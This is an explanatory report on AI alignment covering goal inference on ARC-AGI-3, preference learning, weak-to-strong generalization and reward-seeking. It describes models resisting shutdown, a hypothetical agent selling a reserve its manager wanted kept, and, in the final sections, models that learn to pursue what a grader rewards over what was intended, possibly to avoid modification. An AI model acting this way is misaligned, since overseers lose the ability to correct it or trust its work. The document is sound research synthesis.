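High stakes are a better reason for continued deference. If a wrong sale would lose 8,000 units instead of 8, the agent should refuse to sell without approval even at q = 0.001. But it has to know that the stakes are high, which again depends on its prior.

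Designers could instead make deference a separate requirement that holds whatever the agent believes about T. Neth thinks it is more tractable to ensure that AI systems let themselves be switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state. He acknowledges that this might fail and mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that behaviour is role-play. With a separate requirement, designers give up the main attraction of assistance games, that deference follows from the agent's own objective. They also have to specify the requirement. The manager could forbid the agent to sell any asset without approval, which would protect the reserve under any prior, as long as the agent counted what it was doing as selling an asset.

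## Can current AI systems work out goals and preferences that nobody states?

The best AI systems can now work out the unstated aim of an unfamiliar game and win it in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. The main evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that gives players neither the rules nor the aim. There is less evidence on inferring people's preferences, and most of it comes from older models, which learned little from repeated choices and often failed to notice that a request was incomplete.

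### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and nothing changes between turns. Each game uses some of these controls: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and relied on ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. An AI player is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

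*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) explains one of the games, ft09. The grid shows answer squares next to goal squares. Clicking an answer square changes its colour to the next in a fixed sequence. Each goal square contains a small pattern, and each position in the pattern shows the colour that the answer square in that direction should have. The level ends when every answer square matches. In later levels, a click may also change nearby squares.

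After each action, the player receives the new grid and the number of the current level. Suppose a player guesses that all the answer squares should be the same colour. If they arrange this and the level doesn't end, they can drop the guess. If they then follow the patterns in the goal squares and the next level appears, the second guess gains support. It might still be wrong in some detail, such as whether every square matters, but the player can test it again on the next level.

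Each level's score compares the number of actions the AI takes, a, with a human baseline, h. The score is (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the score. The game score is an average of the level scores, with more weight on later levels. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, the weights are 1 to 5, and the game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75)/15 = 25%.

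When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that some people can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who finished it, so it leaves out those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

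### Results during 2026

The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize does not make public, though the December report does not specify which games it covers. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
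| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper. A player that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. So in March even the best model rarely completed the introductory levels at close to the human pace.

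The two September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

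OpenAI had already shown in July how much this matters. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but neither change gave Sol any information about the rules or the aim. The lower score understated what Sol could infer because it also reflected the loss of Sol's earlier reasoning.

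Faisal (2026) gives the December figure in *ARC Prize 2026* and also reports that the team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. All the winning systems can run offline, so this level of performance does not require access to a company's largest model.

Training on similar games could account for some of the improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games and train on them. It suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told which test it was taking. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games starts with a good idea of what their designers tend to want. This is still a way of inferring an aim, but it may not help with other kinds of aims.

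### What the extra machinery does

Several teams have built harnesses to help models learn unfamiliar environments. When the teams remove one part of a harness at a time, the change in score gives some indication of whether models have more trouble working out how a game works or planning once they know.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes its beliefs about the game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness replays the whole history through the program and reports every wrong prediction, and the model uses these errors to revise the program. The model then chooses a target, and a search procedure searches the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it, without using any moves in the real game. The harness carries out this plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

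On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues then tested weakened versions of Schema with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Beliefs written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
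| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Planning was clearly the problem in one level of a game called LS20. The player has to change a symbol to match a target by touching a moving marker at the right time, without running out of energy. Without the planning tools, the model still had a program that passed all 252 checks against its history, but it worked out its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system.

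In an earlier level of the same game, the model wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable. The version that did not stop when predictions failed carried on for 42 actions after the first failure, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. In a third game, AR25, the version without the history check changed its program to fit the current level, which made the program worse at explaining earlier levels. The share of past observations that it reproduced fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

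OPINE-World also has a language model write and check a program, but it separately records, in plain language, any guesses that are too vague to program. It turns each guess about what wins the game into a yes-or-no condition and plans a route to a state that meets it. If the player reaches that state and the level doesn't end, either the guess or some part of the model of the game is wrong. Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed falsification.

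Pursuing a suspected aim won't reveal a rule that the model has never thought of, so OPINE-World also keeps statistics on what each action does to each type of object. The games contain no randomness. If the same action on the same type of object has different effects, the model must be missing some distinction, such as the object's colour. The system looks for a distinction that separates the results, and then gives each remaining group a priority for further testing:

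priority = 1 − (number of times the most common result occurred)/(1 + number of tests).

An action tested once gets 0.5. An action that has given the same result five times gets 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. An action whose ten results split evenly between two outcomes gets 1 − 5/11, or about 0.55. The player is therefore more likely to test actions that are new or unexplained.

OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 1.5% to 78.4%. Without the statistics, the model scored 58.2% and completed 12 games instead of 20. Courtis and colleagues read the records and found that the largest losses occurred when the model never discovered a rule it needed. In two games it kept repeating similar sequences and left other actions untested. Random exploration was not a good substitute. Directed exploration could also waste moves on objects unrelated to the aim, though the player often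 couldn't know this in advance.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong model doesn't need to write a program. VISTA gives the model pictures of the game, stores every frame and lets the model look back at any of them in detail. The model reasons in ordinary language and keeps two files of notes. Han and colleagues added the parts in stages, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

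| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up with grids of numbers | 13.33% |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.32% |
| More actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82% |
| Two files of notes | 70.05% |
| Visual memory that the model can search | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00% |

Pictures made a large difference in the simplest set-up. But when Han and colleagues put the grids of numbers back into the complete system, it did about as well as before and used more text. This suggests that being able to go back and check what happened mattered more than the format.

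These experiments do not identify a single bottleneck. In OPINE-World, failures usually came from a missing discovery. In Schema, removing the means of correcting beliefs did about as much damage as removing the means of planning, and ten games are too few to rank the two. VISTA's results suggest that unreliable memory causes many of the failures, since a player needs its past observations both to infer rules and to plan. None of the experiments tests whether a model inferred the aim separately from whether it inferred the other rules, so they can't show how often a model understood how a game worked but not what counted as winning.

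All three teams used the public games. ARC Prize made these easier than the private games and does not accept results on them as evidence of progress. Its paper describes a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's results are better evidence that models can infer unfamiliar aims, because they came from private games and an adapter that was not specific to ARC-AGI-3.

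### How people look for the aim

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games. Their paper, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compares 144 completed games by 64 people with the written reasoning from 119 successful runs of VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World.

Both people and models were sometimes unsure what a level required. People mentioned at least one possible aim on 36 of the 57 recorded occasions when this happened, and models did so on 79 of 83. In AR25, where the player moves shapes and mirrors, a model using Schema wrote that the aim was unknown. It considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and then used feedback from the game to find the correct aim.

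People were more willing than the models to act without a theory. Of the actions people took to learn something, 41% explored an unfamiliar situation without a particular hypothesis, compared with 11% for the models. In both groups, about half of the actions aimed at learning tested a specific hypothesis. People also gave descriptions that left details open in half of their games, compared with 14% of the models' runs. For example, one player described an enemy as following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it stayed.

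People and models both relied on what they already knew. One person assumed the green end of a maze was the goal before reaching it, and a model recognised that ft09 was similar to the puzzle Lights Out. People identified 4% of rules before seeing them in action, while the models identified between 7% and 11%, depending on the model. On average, people recognised a rule 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for the models. Once they understood all the main rules of a level, people took another 95 actions to complete it, compared with 49 for the models.

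The models therefore seem quicker at both inference and planning, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Liu and colleagues told the human players that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and people don't put every realisation into words. The models write their beliefs explicitly in programs and notes, so each belief is easier to date. This may also be why the researchers recorded 593 mistaken conclusions by models and only 15 by people. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of their mistakes. A language model did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked samples by hand and found few errors.

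### Why a game's aim is easier to find than a person's

ARC Prize made sure that players could discover the goals of the games in ARC-AGI-3. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, later levels build on it, and ARC Prize removed any game that fewer than two people could complete in testing. Most human goals have not been tested in this way, and ARC Prize notes that the games also have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

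The games also signal success to the player. T is completing the level, and the level number shows whether the player has done so. This signal is rare but accurate, and there is no gap E between it and T. Even a level completed by a shortcut the designers hadn't intended would count as complete. A player who wrongly thinks they have won finds out immediately, whereas the factory agent gets no signal that selling the maintenance reserve is a mistake.

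Mistakes also have little consequence, because players can restart a level. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench too, a set of text games with hidden rules and hidden aims, where a player has only a few lives and can lose one by giving a wrong answer. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and lost 96 lives. With Schema, it won 19 games and lost 34 lives. Better inference made it more successful and more careful, but it still received feedback on every mistake.

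### Learning someone's preferences from their choices

An assistant rarely gets a signal that it has satisfied a person's preferences, but the person's choices give some evidence of what they are. Suppose an assistant thinks a traveller is equally likely to care mainly about price or mainly about time. A traveller who cares mainly about price would take the cheaper of two flights 80% of the time, and one who cares mainly about time would take it 30% of the time. After seeing the traveller choose the cheaper flight once, the assistant should assign a probability of 8/11, or 73%, to price mattering most. After three such choices between similar pairs of flights, that probability should be 95%. If the cheaper flight is also the faster one, choosing it gives little evidence of whether the traveller cares more about price or time.

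Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared language models with an optimal Bayesian assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated traveller had fixed preferences about price, departure time, duration and number of stops. In each of five rounds, each system recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The Bayesian assistant updated its beliefs about the preferences after every round and improved steadily, while the language models hardly improved after the first round. Human participants did not match the Bayesian assistant, but they made better use of the later rounds than the models did.

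Qiu and colleagues improved some of the models by training them to imitate the Bayesian assistant, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them to imitate an assistant that already knew the traveller's preferences and always gave the right answer. A possible reason is that the Bayesian assistant's guesses show what to recommend when the evidence is still weak. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at online shopping, which the training had not covered.

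The simulated travellers made the task easier because their preferences stayed fixed and concerned a short list of features that the assistant could see. The optimal assistant therefore started with a prior that included their true preferences. Real travellers may care about something that no listing mentions, and the assistant would first have to think of it. The models tested predate those that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so their poor results don't show what current systems can do.

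### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant can often avoid difficult inference by asking the user. This helps only if the assistant notices that the request is incomplete and asks a question whose answer would change what it does.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested the second of these abilities in *QuestBench* by removing one necessary piece of information from each problem and asking models to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some failed even on problems they could solve when given all the information, so being able to use a piece of information is not enough to recognise that it is missing.

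In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents shortened descriptions of real software faults, along with a simulated user who had the full details. The agents solved more problems when they got the missing details from the user. But they had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they could not be relied on to ask when details were missing.

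A coding agent that receives a vague request can usually produce code that runs, but unlike a player stuck on a level of ARC-AGI-3, it gets no sign that it has misunderstood. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may notice more. The games provide little evidence about whether models notice an unstated aim, because their players know from the start that they have to discover it.

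### Inferring a rule from scattered training data

In the experiments described so far, the model could see the evidence when it made the inference. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could also piece together a hidden fact from separate training examples. In one experiment, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. No example identified the city, but the trained model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about it. In another, each example gave an input and output of an unknown function. After training, the model could describe the function in words or reverse it without seeing any of the examples again.

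The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated rules. But it showed that removing an explicit statement from the training data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning its content. The examples were accurate, so the models didn't have to learn from labels containing a teacher's mistakes.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to prefer risky options in a series of economic choices, without ever describing it as a risk-taker. When asked about itself, the model said it was inclined to take risks. It had learned a general description of what the training favoured from examples that showed only individual choices. A model trained on many human judgements might infer an unstated standard in the same way, but that standard would describe what people approved of during training, which may leave out part of what they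 want.

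## Can a strong model recover the intended task from a weaker teacher's labels?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model, though rarely as accurate as it would have been with correct labels. How much it improves depends on whether it already knows the task and whether the mistakes in the labels follow a pattern it can learn.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, and it then labels new examples with some errors. They train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, and another copy of the large model on correct labels to give a ceiling for the student's performance. The correct answers correspond to T, the teacher's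 labels to the proxy P, and the teacher's mistakes to the gap E. OpenAI, where they worked, described the question as whether the student would follow the teacher's underlying intent.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student scores 0 if it imitates its teacher perfectly, including the errors.

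### Results by type of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case, but the margins varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Larger students | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as sentiment and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Recovered more | A term that rewards confidence (from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap) |
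| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Recovered less | A chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear gain | Training first on the text of the conversations (10 to 20 points) |

The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label. Training with this term did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student and teacher were close in size.

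The third task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to inferring what people want, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels were human choices between replies, so even a PGR of 1 would have meant reproducing the raters' judgements, including their oversights.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

If the student already represents the intended task, the labels only need to distinguish it from the other tasks the student represents. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 600 right, with its mistakes falling at random. A student trained on many reviews can already tell praise from criticism. The rule "label by sentiment" agrees with about 600 of the teacher's labels, while an unrelated rule agrees with about 500, give or take 16. That difference is easily large enough to identify sentiment as the intended task, and the student can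 then label reviews more accurately than the teacher did.

Burns and colleagues confirmed the claim about scattered errors on a dataset of science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

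An experiment with images makes it less likely that students outperform their teacher only because they saw the answers during pre-training. The students had learned from unlabelled images, and the teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how the effect develops during pre-training. They trained 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from throughout pre-training, each on labels from a model with about a billion parameters that judged which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat the teacher. Later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off.

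A student's success correlated closely with how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model before this training. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the R² was about 0.90. Some of that correlation is expected, because each student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen model.

Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem in a simplified setting. The right answer depends on a single direction v* among d dimensions, and the student has to find it. They represent pre-training by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. A randomly chosen direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with v*, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. From such a start, a student learns almost nothing even from correct labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. If pre-training instead provides a direction w whose cosine with v* is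 at least some threshold τ, then after t steps of training on weak labels

E‖w − v*‖² ≤ c(2 − 2τ) + (1 − c)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²) + a term that vanishes as d grows,

where E on the left denotes an average and c = (1 − δμ/d)ᵗ shrinks as training continues. The first term is the error at the edge of the favourable region. The second is a floor that depends on the step size δ, the noise G in individual examples, the curvature μ of the loss and the teacher's bias φ. Training moves the bound from the first towards the second, so a biased teacher limits how close the student is guaranteed to get.

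The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to v* than its teacher if the teacher lies outside the favourable region, but not if the teacher lies inside it. It also requires the main pattern in the unlabelled data to be relevant to the task. Real pre-training is much more complicated than finding one direction, so the experiments with saved versions are the stronger evidence about language models.

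In some theoretical models, weak-to-strong generalisation can occur without pre-training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks that compute fixed random features of the input. In some of the cases it covers, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs exactly when the part of the target above a certain degree of complexity is negligible compared with the teacher's error. Yao and colleagues acknowledge such results and limit their claim to language models.

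### Finding a skill without losing others

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how quickly a student can learn a skill for which pre-training has only roughly prepared it. In their model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pre-training has narrowed the student's search for each direction to an s-dimensional subspace. The teacher is a small network that specialises in one task.

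They prove that the student can find the direction for that task with about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, however large d is. Their simulation uses s = 128 and d = 1,024, which gives about 1,450 examples. The relevant parts of the student came close to the right direction (a cosine of about 0.95) within 10,000 steps, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not come that close after 20 million steps.

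The first student's queries to the teacher used inputs from the relevant subspace, while the fine-tuned student received random inputs. The first student's training also mathematically transformed the teacher's answers, which made the signal easier to detect. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The student "surpasses" its teacher here in a different sense from the one Burns and colleagues meant. It keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher never had, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it finds the target direction more accurately than the teacher did. The result therefore explains how a weak teacher can point to a skill, but not how a student corrects the teacher's mistakes. The proof covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and reward functions of a particular symmetric form, and it does not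 analyse the second layer. It shows that the student's internal features for other tasks survive, but not that its answers remain good.

### When the student learns the teacher

Now suppose the teacher in the film example is wrong about the 400 longest reviews and right about the other 600. The rule "label by sentiment" agrees with 600 labels, but "label by sentiment, and reverse the label for long reviews" agrees with all 1,000. A student that fits the labels as well as it can will learn the second rule. The teacher's accuracy is 60% in both versions of the example, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a student can recover the intended task.

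Burns and colleagues constructed sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. Students learned to reproduce the errors much faster when they fell on the longest prompts than when they came from a real weak model. In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt giving the teacher's opinion, so copying the teacher required no skill. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

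More data can make the problem worse. With unlimited examples, ordinary training would reproduce the teacher exactly, giving a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that many newer methods for teaching reasoning have the same weakness, because they train the student to match an output distribution defined by the teacher. Its own method uses how the teacher changed during its training only to guide which of the student's updates to strengthen.

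The mathematics of inherited errors is simplest for a student that learns linearly, such as a new output layer on a frozen model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions remain from the labels it was trained on. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend this to a choice between several teachers. In the main case they consider, we can split the teacher's mean squared error into a part I that the student is able to represent, and so inherits, and a part F that it filters out. If A is the error the student would have even with correct labels, then

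teacher's error = I + F, student's error = A + I, gain = F − A.

Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers' average error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We get these figures if A = 2 and the teachers' error consists of a component of 4 and a component of 1. If the student filters out the larger component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the smaller one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than using the teacher's answers directly.

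The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best one. A teacher with large errors that the student filters out may be more useful than one with small errors that the student inherits. Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers by their own errors can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than it would be under the best weighting.

Burns and colleagues found that more capable students did better on language tasks. This theory seems to predict that they should do worse, because a student that can represent every error filters out none. The two are compatible because a student may be able to represent a pattern without learning it in a short training run. A large pre-trained model may find the task much easier to learn than a small model's peculiar mistakes. The prediction would apply again if training continued for long enough, or if the mistakes were also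 easy to learn.

### Choosing labels and teachers

If some labels are more reliable than others, the designer can train the student on only the more reliable ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to use the teacher's internal state at the end of an answer to predict whether that answer is correct. Training this network requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, they trained the network on one set of multiple-choice exams and used it to select labels on five others.

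The smallest Qwen3 model taught the 14-billion-parameter version with these results.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student after training on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Student after training on trusted weak labels | 87.1% |
| Student after training on correct labels | 87.0% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovery, which measures improvement from the untrained student's performance instead of the teacher's. Here it is 7.7/7.6, or 101%. Recovery was 93% to 114% on general knowledge and about 90% on mathematics. On chess it was 98% to 110% for Qwen3 students but as low as 76% for OLMo2 students.

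These figures aren't comparable with PGR. Under Burns and colleagues' formula, the student in the table would score 0.78 before any training, because it already performs much better than its teacher. Recovery is stricter here because it excludes what the student could already do.

Some students did better with trusted weak labels than with the same number of correct ones. On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers. The largest student scored 43.6% with these answers, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves and 39.9% with ordinary training on correct labels. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. It favoured easier puzzles, but matching the difficulty alone did not help the larger students. The remaining 0.5-point difference may arise because the dataset marked some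 of the teacher's good moves as wrong.

A designer may also want to choose between teachers without having any correct labels, but Li and Cai show that this can be impossible. In one example, two targets are consistent with the same teachers' labels and students' predictions. Learning from the first teacher reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25 under one target but increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 under the other. The designer cannot tell which target is correct by collecting more unlabelled data, as with the unidentifiable objectives discussed earlier.

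A few correct labels can be enough to identify the intended task. The number required depends on how far apart the candidate students are and on how many directions of disagreement between them remain unresolved, which is always fewer than the number of teachers. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. These results assume squared error and a linear learner with the same settings for every teacher, so they don't directly cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

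### Spurious patterns and unfamiliar questions

A spurious correlation is a pattern that happens to match the labels without being part of the task. The test with long prompts comes close to testing this, since length had nothing to do with the right answer. Training on weak labels may still leave the right concept inside the model. Burns and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on correct labels scored 72% on average when it read the original model and 78% when it read a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the intended concept easier to read, although finding it still took correct labels and the student's own answers scored below 78%.

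Weak supervision may also cover only part of the task, because people can often judge easy cases reliably but can barely judge hard ones. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. So even with error-free labels, a model may not recover the hard part of a task, depending on how much the easy and hard parts have in common.

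Skills sometimes transfer further than this. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that learned only mathematics from a small expert improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, above the expert's 51.8%. Direct imitation of the expert raised the student's score to 54.4%. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, direct imitation lowered the score from 26.3% to 25.9%, a drop too small to be good evidence that the student absorbed the expert's limitations.

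The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues built transferred well between datasets with the same format, but less well to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A designer who relies on such a filter therefore needs correct labels for a task that resembles the real one.

### From weak models to people

These results are only partly reassuring about incomplete objectives in general, as the sentiment example shows. The labels with scattered mistakes did not logically imply that sentiment was the intended task. They favoured it over the other rules the student was likely to learn, and pre-training determined which rules those were. In most of these experiments the intended task was familiar, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, so it was a strong candidate from the start. An objective that the student has no concept of, or that nobody has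 settled yet, would be much harder to recover.

Human mistakes may also be easier to learn than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from so much human writing. Imitating a human teacher would then come easily, as it did when the prompt contained the teacher's opinion. A manager who always approves plans that sell the maintenance reserve is making a consistent mistake of this kind. A student that learned from those approvals could fit them perfectly with the rule "more output is better". It might know from its reading that factories need reserves, but fitting the approvals would give it no reason to use that knowledge. (A model that learns the grader's errors may also start to exploit them.)

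Success is also hard to measure, because PGR requires correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter most in supervising a more capable system. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language datasets. They also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted human choices, and did not train another system to maximise the predicted reward. They suggest a test closer to the real problem, in which people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, would label data for a strong model on questions whose answers experts know. The labels would then contain human mistakes, and researchers could still check what the model had recovered.

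## Do models that infer what is scored pursue what was intended?

A model that has worked out both what its designers want and what its grader rewards can pursue either. Where the grader rewarded what the designers wanted during training, both aims led to the same behaviour and reward, so the training record doesn't show which one the model acquired. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which found that unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 favoured what the grader rewards more as training went on, though not equally on every task.

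### Two aims with the same training record

Suppose a grader scores 990 of 1,000 training tasks correctly and gets 10 wrong, perhaps because it saw only part of what happened. On the 990 tasks, a model that does what was intended earns the same reward as one that does what the grader rewards. On the other 10, only the second model earns the reward, so training on an imperfect grader favours doing what the grader rewards over doing what was intended.

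Better inference doesn't remove the ambiguity. A more capable factory agent is more likely to realise both that the manager wants to keep the maintenance reserve and that the scoring program counts only output. A weak model may not know that a grader exists.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than reward hacking, the use of a particular trick to get a high score. For example, a model could learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without any general tendency to please graders. Their definition also covers a model that satisfies the grader only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further modification.

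The factory example shows what it takes to detect reward-seeking. Suppose one agent does what the manager wants, another does what it believes the grader rewards, and a third values output for its own sake.

| Situation | Serves the manager | Follows the grader | Values output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Raises output to 8 | Raises output to 8 | Raises output to 8 |
| Capacity full; manager wants the reserve, grader counts output | Keeps the reserve | Sells it | Sells it |
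| Capacity full; manager wants output, grader counts the reserve | Sells it | Keeps the reserve | Sells it |

A single conflict between the manager and the grader distinguishes the agent that serves the manager from the other two, which still act alike. The agent that follows the grader behaves differently from both of the others only when the manager and the grader swap preferences.

The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to add training cases in which the proxy and the true objective differ. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work poorly against reward-seeking. If the grader scores the new cases correctly, a model that predicts the grader's scores also gets full marks on them.

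### Would a superintelligence notice that its goal was absurd?

An older dispute is about whether a highly intelligent system could follow a badly specified goal at all. In a common example, a machine that is supposed to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories are incoherent because the machine is clever enough to defeat every attempt to stop it, yet thinks it can be kind to people by doing something they desperately oppose.

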